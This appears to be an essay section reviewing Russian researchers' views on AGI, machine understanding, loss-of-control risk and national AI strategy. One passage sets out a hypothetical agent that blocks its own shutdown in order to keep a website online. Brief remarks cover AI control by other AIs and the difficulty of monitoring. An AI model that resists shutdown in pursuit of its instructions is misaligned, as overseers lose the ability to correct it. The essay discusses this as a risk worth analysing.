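Sberbank's experts disagreed about whether AGI required a theory of consciousness. Dubrovsky, who took part in the discussions, recalls that several prominent AI specialists thought improving existing methods would be enough and regarded consciousness as "solid fog". He blames this attitude on the influence of Alan Turing, who defined intelligence as the ability to perform tasks, regardless of inner experience. Dubrovsky credits that approach with opening the computer age but thinks AGI needs something more.

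Dubrovsky argues that experience evolved in animals that moved around in a changing environment, and that it let them try out actions in imagination before risking them. He says AGI needs much the same ability to solve new problems in many settings. He adds that a conscious state always has two sides, awareness of an object and awareness of oneself, and that each corrects the other. Someone carrying a heavy tray upstairs notices both the next step and a tiring arm, and adjusts to both. A robot may have a camera for the stairs and a separate check on its motors, but in the robots he describes the two barely influence each other. He wants philosophers to analyse such features of experience so that engineers can build working equivalents.

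This demand is more modest than it first appears. An engineer could give a robot better self-monitoring without taking any view on consciousness, and Dubrovsky does not show that the philosophy of experience would produce a better design than ordinary engineering. He also admits that nobody yet has the technology to reproduce most of what he describes. Progress since 2021 supports the specialists' side of the argument, because developers made language models far more general without a theory of consciousness.

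Konstantin Vorontsov, who heads the machine intelligence laboratory at MIPT, doubted that networks understand anything, but for a different reason. In *Artificial Neural Networks*, an undated Serious Science text of his lecture from the GPT-3 period, he explains that researchers rate language models by "perplexity". A model that always gives a probability of one in ten to the word that actually comes next has a perplexity of 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely words. People who guess hidden words score about 10, and the newest models at the time had reached that score. Vorontsov still called neural networks "only an imitation of true intelligence", arguing that they contain no model of understanding.

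That shows only that nobody designed understanding into the network. Understanding might still have developed during training, as Burtsev suggested when he said that a network may build its own ontology. Vorontsov reported that researchers were trying to add knowledge of the world and logical reasoning to language models, a remedy close to Burtsev's hybrid. Vorontsov thought the automatic design of networks could bring the next breakthrough, while Burtsev expected no quick results from it.

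Mikhailov (2026), a colleague of Dubrovsky's at the Institute of Philosophy, denies that thinking requires consciousness. His article *Мыслят ли большие языковые модели?* ("Do large language models think?") starts from a 1712 letter in which Leibniz described music as the hidden arithmetic of a mind that does not know it is counting. If much of thinking is hidden in this way, people cannot find out what thinking is by looking inward, and they cannot use the feeling of understanding to test whether a machine understands. Mikhailov also rejects the argument that a machine must be thinking because it behaves as if it were. He prefers to ask which computations thinking needs and whether language models perform them.

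Grammar is his main example. In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that statistics could never capture it, partly because words that belong together can be any distance apart. In "The man I met yesterday in the street where we walk with the children is an old friend", the verb "is" belongs to "man", thirteen words earlier. A program that looks back only a few words will miss the connection. A transformer weighs all the earlier words, and it produces long nested sentences without having been given rules of grammar. Mikhailov thinks Chomsky was right about the statistical models of the time, but that practice has refuted the general claim. It remains unclear how far the skill extends. Transformers still fail at some kinds of task on tests that require applying a learned rule to new combinations. People do better, but they also make mistakes on the hardest items.

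Mikhailov also claims a deeper similarity between brains and models. According to one theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. He thinks a transformer does the same kind of thing when it weighs the words in its context, and that both gradually reduce uncertainty. The comparison is loose, because a transformer checks its predictions against real text during training but receives no error signal when it answers a question. It then only weighs the words in its context.

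He is more convincing against John Searle's "Chinese room". Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows written instructions for arranging Chinese characters, and so produces sensible replies. Since the person does not understand Chinese, Searle concluded that a computer running a program does not understand either. Mikhailov replies that no single nerve cell understands Chinese, yet a brain can. Understanding, if it exists, belongs to the whole system. He concludes that language models do understand in a functional sense, but differ from brains in four ways:

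- **Energy.** A brain runs on about 20 watts, while training a large model takes megawatts for weeks.
- **Learning.** A brain adjusts its connections locally and all the time. A model learns in a separate phase, through corrections that pass back through the whole network.
- **Meaning.** For a model, "apple" gets its meaning from its relations to words such as "fruit" and "garden". A person also knows the taste and the weight in the hand.
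- **Time.** Experience keeps changing a brain, whereas a model's weights stay fixed while people use it.

Mikhailov argues that models give confident false answers because a model working only with text cannot check its output against the world. He accepts that an agent can, and this matters more as models increasingly run code and search for evidence. He leaves open whether reducing uncertainty without a body to test the results is enough to count as thinking.

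In 2020 Burtsev complained that GPT had no purpose. He was pointing to a missing function rather than missing experience, which puts him closer to Mikhailov's way of asking the question than to Dubrovsky's. He may have heard Dubrovsky's side in person at Sberbank's discussions, but Dubrovsky does not name the specialists who spoke there, so his account can't confirm it. Whatever Burtsev said on the podcast about whether language models think, he was talking about much weaker models than Mikhailov had in mind.

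### Is loss of control a real danger?

Alexander Kugaevskikh, who runs a master's programme in AI systems at ITMO University in St Petersburg, told the Russian state-funded broadcaster RT on 1 December 2026 that fears of losing control of AI were completely unfounded. He argued that AI could make decisions too complex for people to follow and still remain under control, because it has no self-awareness and does not set its own goals. Even if it improved itself, he said, it would still be a tool for solving the problems people give it.

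However, an AI system can resist correction without having goals of its own. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a website online at all times. Switching the agent off would put that goal at risk, so an agent that plans well might find a way to prevent it, although nobody asked it to. Kugaevskikh rules out a machine that rebels on its own account, but he does not rule out this kind of resistance, which comes from pursuing instructions too far.

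He also suspected that developers who call for a slowdown want laws that restrict competition by setting requirements few companies and laboratories could meet. The mathematician Semenov (2023) had taken a different view of such warnings in *Искусственный интеллект в обществе* ("Artificial intelligence in society"). He accepted that publicity and competition could play a part, but thought the main motive was genuine concern. He found it unprecedented that the leaders of the field were sounding the alarm themselves, and on a larger scale than the creators of nuclear weapons had done. He also noted that six months after an open letter called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, none of the authors questioned about it seemed to report that any training had stopped. A company can profit from a warning that is also true, so its motives do not show whether the danger is real.

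Kugaevskikh himself had described a way of losing control two months earlier. He told RT on 30 September that the technology had grown into the term "general" or "strong" AI, though models still made things up and had trouble with critical thinking. He warned that the more decisions people hand over to models, the less they will understand how the whole system works, until they no longer have the skill to take over in a crisis. If people cannot take back control when they need to, they have lost it, even if the machine has no will of its own. His two interviews are therefore consistent only if "loss of control" refers solely to a machine with a will of its own.

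In December he did see one serious danger, to information security. Anthropic had reported a theoretical break of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards for protecting data and digital signatures against future quantum computers. Kugaevskikh wanted to know whether the attack had defeated only particular algorithms or the mathematics beneath them. He thought that an attack on the mathematics would put all cryptography at risk.

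Sergei Kuznetsov, head of the department of data analysis and AI at the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow, considers the threats real. According to RT's summary of 28 October 2026, he said that neural network programs had already behaved in ways their developers did not expect. He also feared that someone could use autonomous systems against particular groups of people, a misuse that could occur even if the systems followed instructions perfectly.

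Kuznetsov thinks international control would be extremely hard because outsiders cannot easily tell what a computing system is for without access to its internal processes. Two data centres may look the same from outside and use the same amount of power while one trains a weather model and the other a weapons system. A country could therefore sign an agreement and hide the scale of its work. "The question is who will arrange this monitoring," Kuznetsov said. He and Kugaevskikh disagree less than the headlines suggest, since Kuznetsov's examples do not depend on machines with their own goals.

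The idea that American companies are using safety to shut out competitors suits RT, a Russian state broadcaster, so its appearance there is weak evidence of what Russian researchers generally think. Kuznetsov made his remarks to the news site of Zvezda, the Defence Ministry's television channel, and RT shortened them. But RT has also carried other views. In September it reported the view of Alexander Kononov, a futurologist at the Academy's Institute for Systems Analysis, that researchers should make AI safer instead of holding it back. On the same day as Kuznetsov's warning, it ran an interview in which the security specialist Igor Bederov said that people must be able to intervene in AI's work.

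Gennady Krasnikov, the head of the Russian Academy of Sciences, told RIA Novosti in September 2026 that nobody can stop AI's development and that AI will become harder for people to control. He said one AI should therefore control another, perhaps with a third for extra safety. Moscow 24 reported on 14 September that Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, also considered fears of AI escaping control reasonable and said that states should agree on common principles of regulation.

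Burtsev's surviving remarks do not place him on either side. His complaint that GPT lacks purpose matches what Kugaevskikh now says about goals, but the planning assistant Burtsev hoped for could still take an instruction too far. The podcast's long discussion of ethics took place in roughly the years when Russia's AI Alliance, a group of leading technology companies, drew up a national code of AI ethics, which Semenov dates to October 2021. Ethics was topical then, so its place in the podcast does not by itself show that Burtsev worried about losing control.

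### What should Russia do?

In 2021 Dubrovsky thought it pointless for Russia to chase its competitors along established lines of research, because it was too far behind. He wanted a breakthrough to AGI, a new kind of AI, instead. Sberbank was already involved in national policy. Guseva (2026) says in the lecture *Нейротехнологии и искусственный интеллект* ("Neurotechnologies and artificial intelligence") that the bank won a competition in 2019 to write Russia's road map for AI, at a contract price of one kopeck.

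Ivan Oseledets, the general director of AIRI, believes that Russia can catch up after all. He explained why in an interview with Sklyuev (2026), *Наука должна оставаться международной* ("Science must remain international"), published in October in the partner section of the newspaper *Vedomosti*. He said Russia should own the technology for making models because it could lose access to foreign ones, and because nobody can develop the technology further without knowing how to build it. He expects Russia to apply its strong tradition in mathematics and physics to building models, including strong AI, and to find clever ways of managing with fewer resources. He did not say what he meant by strong AI or when it might arrive.

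Oseledets estimated that China was about half a year behind the United States and Russia several months behind China, and thought Russia could catch up with China by the end of 2027. That would put Russia perhaps nine months to a year behind the United States now. He gave no test results for this gap, and his examples show Russian teams doing well on narrower tasks. One system, which turns a scan of a machine part into an editable design, scored 91% on a specialised test, against 71% for leading foreign models. Another project produced small language models that answer questions about a supplied text as well as models two to six times larger. These results are useful for a country short of computing power, but they do not show that its general-purpose models are only months behind.

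Oseledets cited Burtsev and his BABILong co-authors, Yuri Kuratov and Aidar Bulatov, as examples of the influence of Russian science. By then Burtsev had been in London for almost four years. Oseledets also said that sanctions hindered research but had not isolated Russian scientists. Asked about brain drain, he said that some people leave and always have. Burtsev, by contrast, had told The Times that he left because he could not do global science from Russia.

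Yuri Vizilter, scientific director of MIPT's AI institute, is more concerned with what kind of society AI will produce. CNews (2026) reported his talk in July under the title *Всеобщее благоденствие, робокоммунизм или цифровой фашизм?* ("Universal prosperity, robocommunism or digital fascism?"). He sees two broad possibilities if progress continues at its present pace. Machines could do most of the work in a society of abundance, leaving people free for creative pursuits, or the same technology could support digital authoritarianism and total control over the individual. He expects the change to come from autonomous agents that can do professional work, alone or in groups. He thinks most people miss this because they judge AI by the latest chatbot. The danger in his authoritarian scenario comes from whoever controls the machines, so keeping AI obedient would not prevent it.

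Guseva cites a September 2023 survey by the New Media Workshop in which 51% of Russians surveyed feared losing their job because of AI, although 69% had never tried using it at work. In a March 2025 survey, 55% said they were not afraid of AI's development and expected it to bring good changes, 12% saw reasons to fear side effects, and 33% did not know what to expect. The results are not directly comparable, since the first survey asked about jobs and the second about AI in general. Both sets of figures come from news reports that did not include the exact questions or sample sizes.

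Russia's law on support for AI, which came into force on 1 September 2026, sets only a general framework. Guseva lists mass unemployment among the risks it leaves unregulated.

Burtsev's only known comment on jobs is about a staff shortage in his own field. It does not address any of this, though the podcast touched on both employment and Russian research. His work does not fit neatly on either side of the argument over technological independence, since iPavlov was a state-backed project but many users of its open software were abroad.
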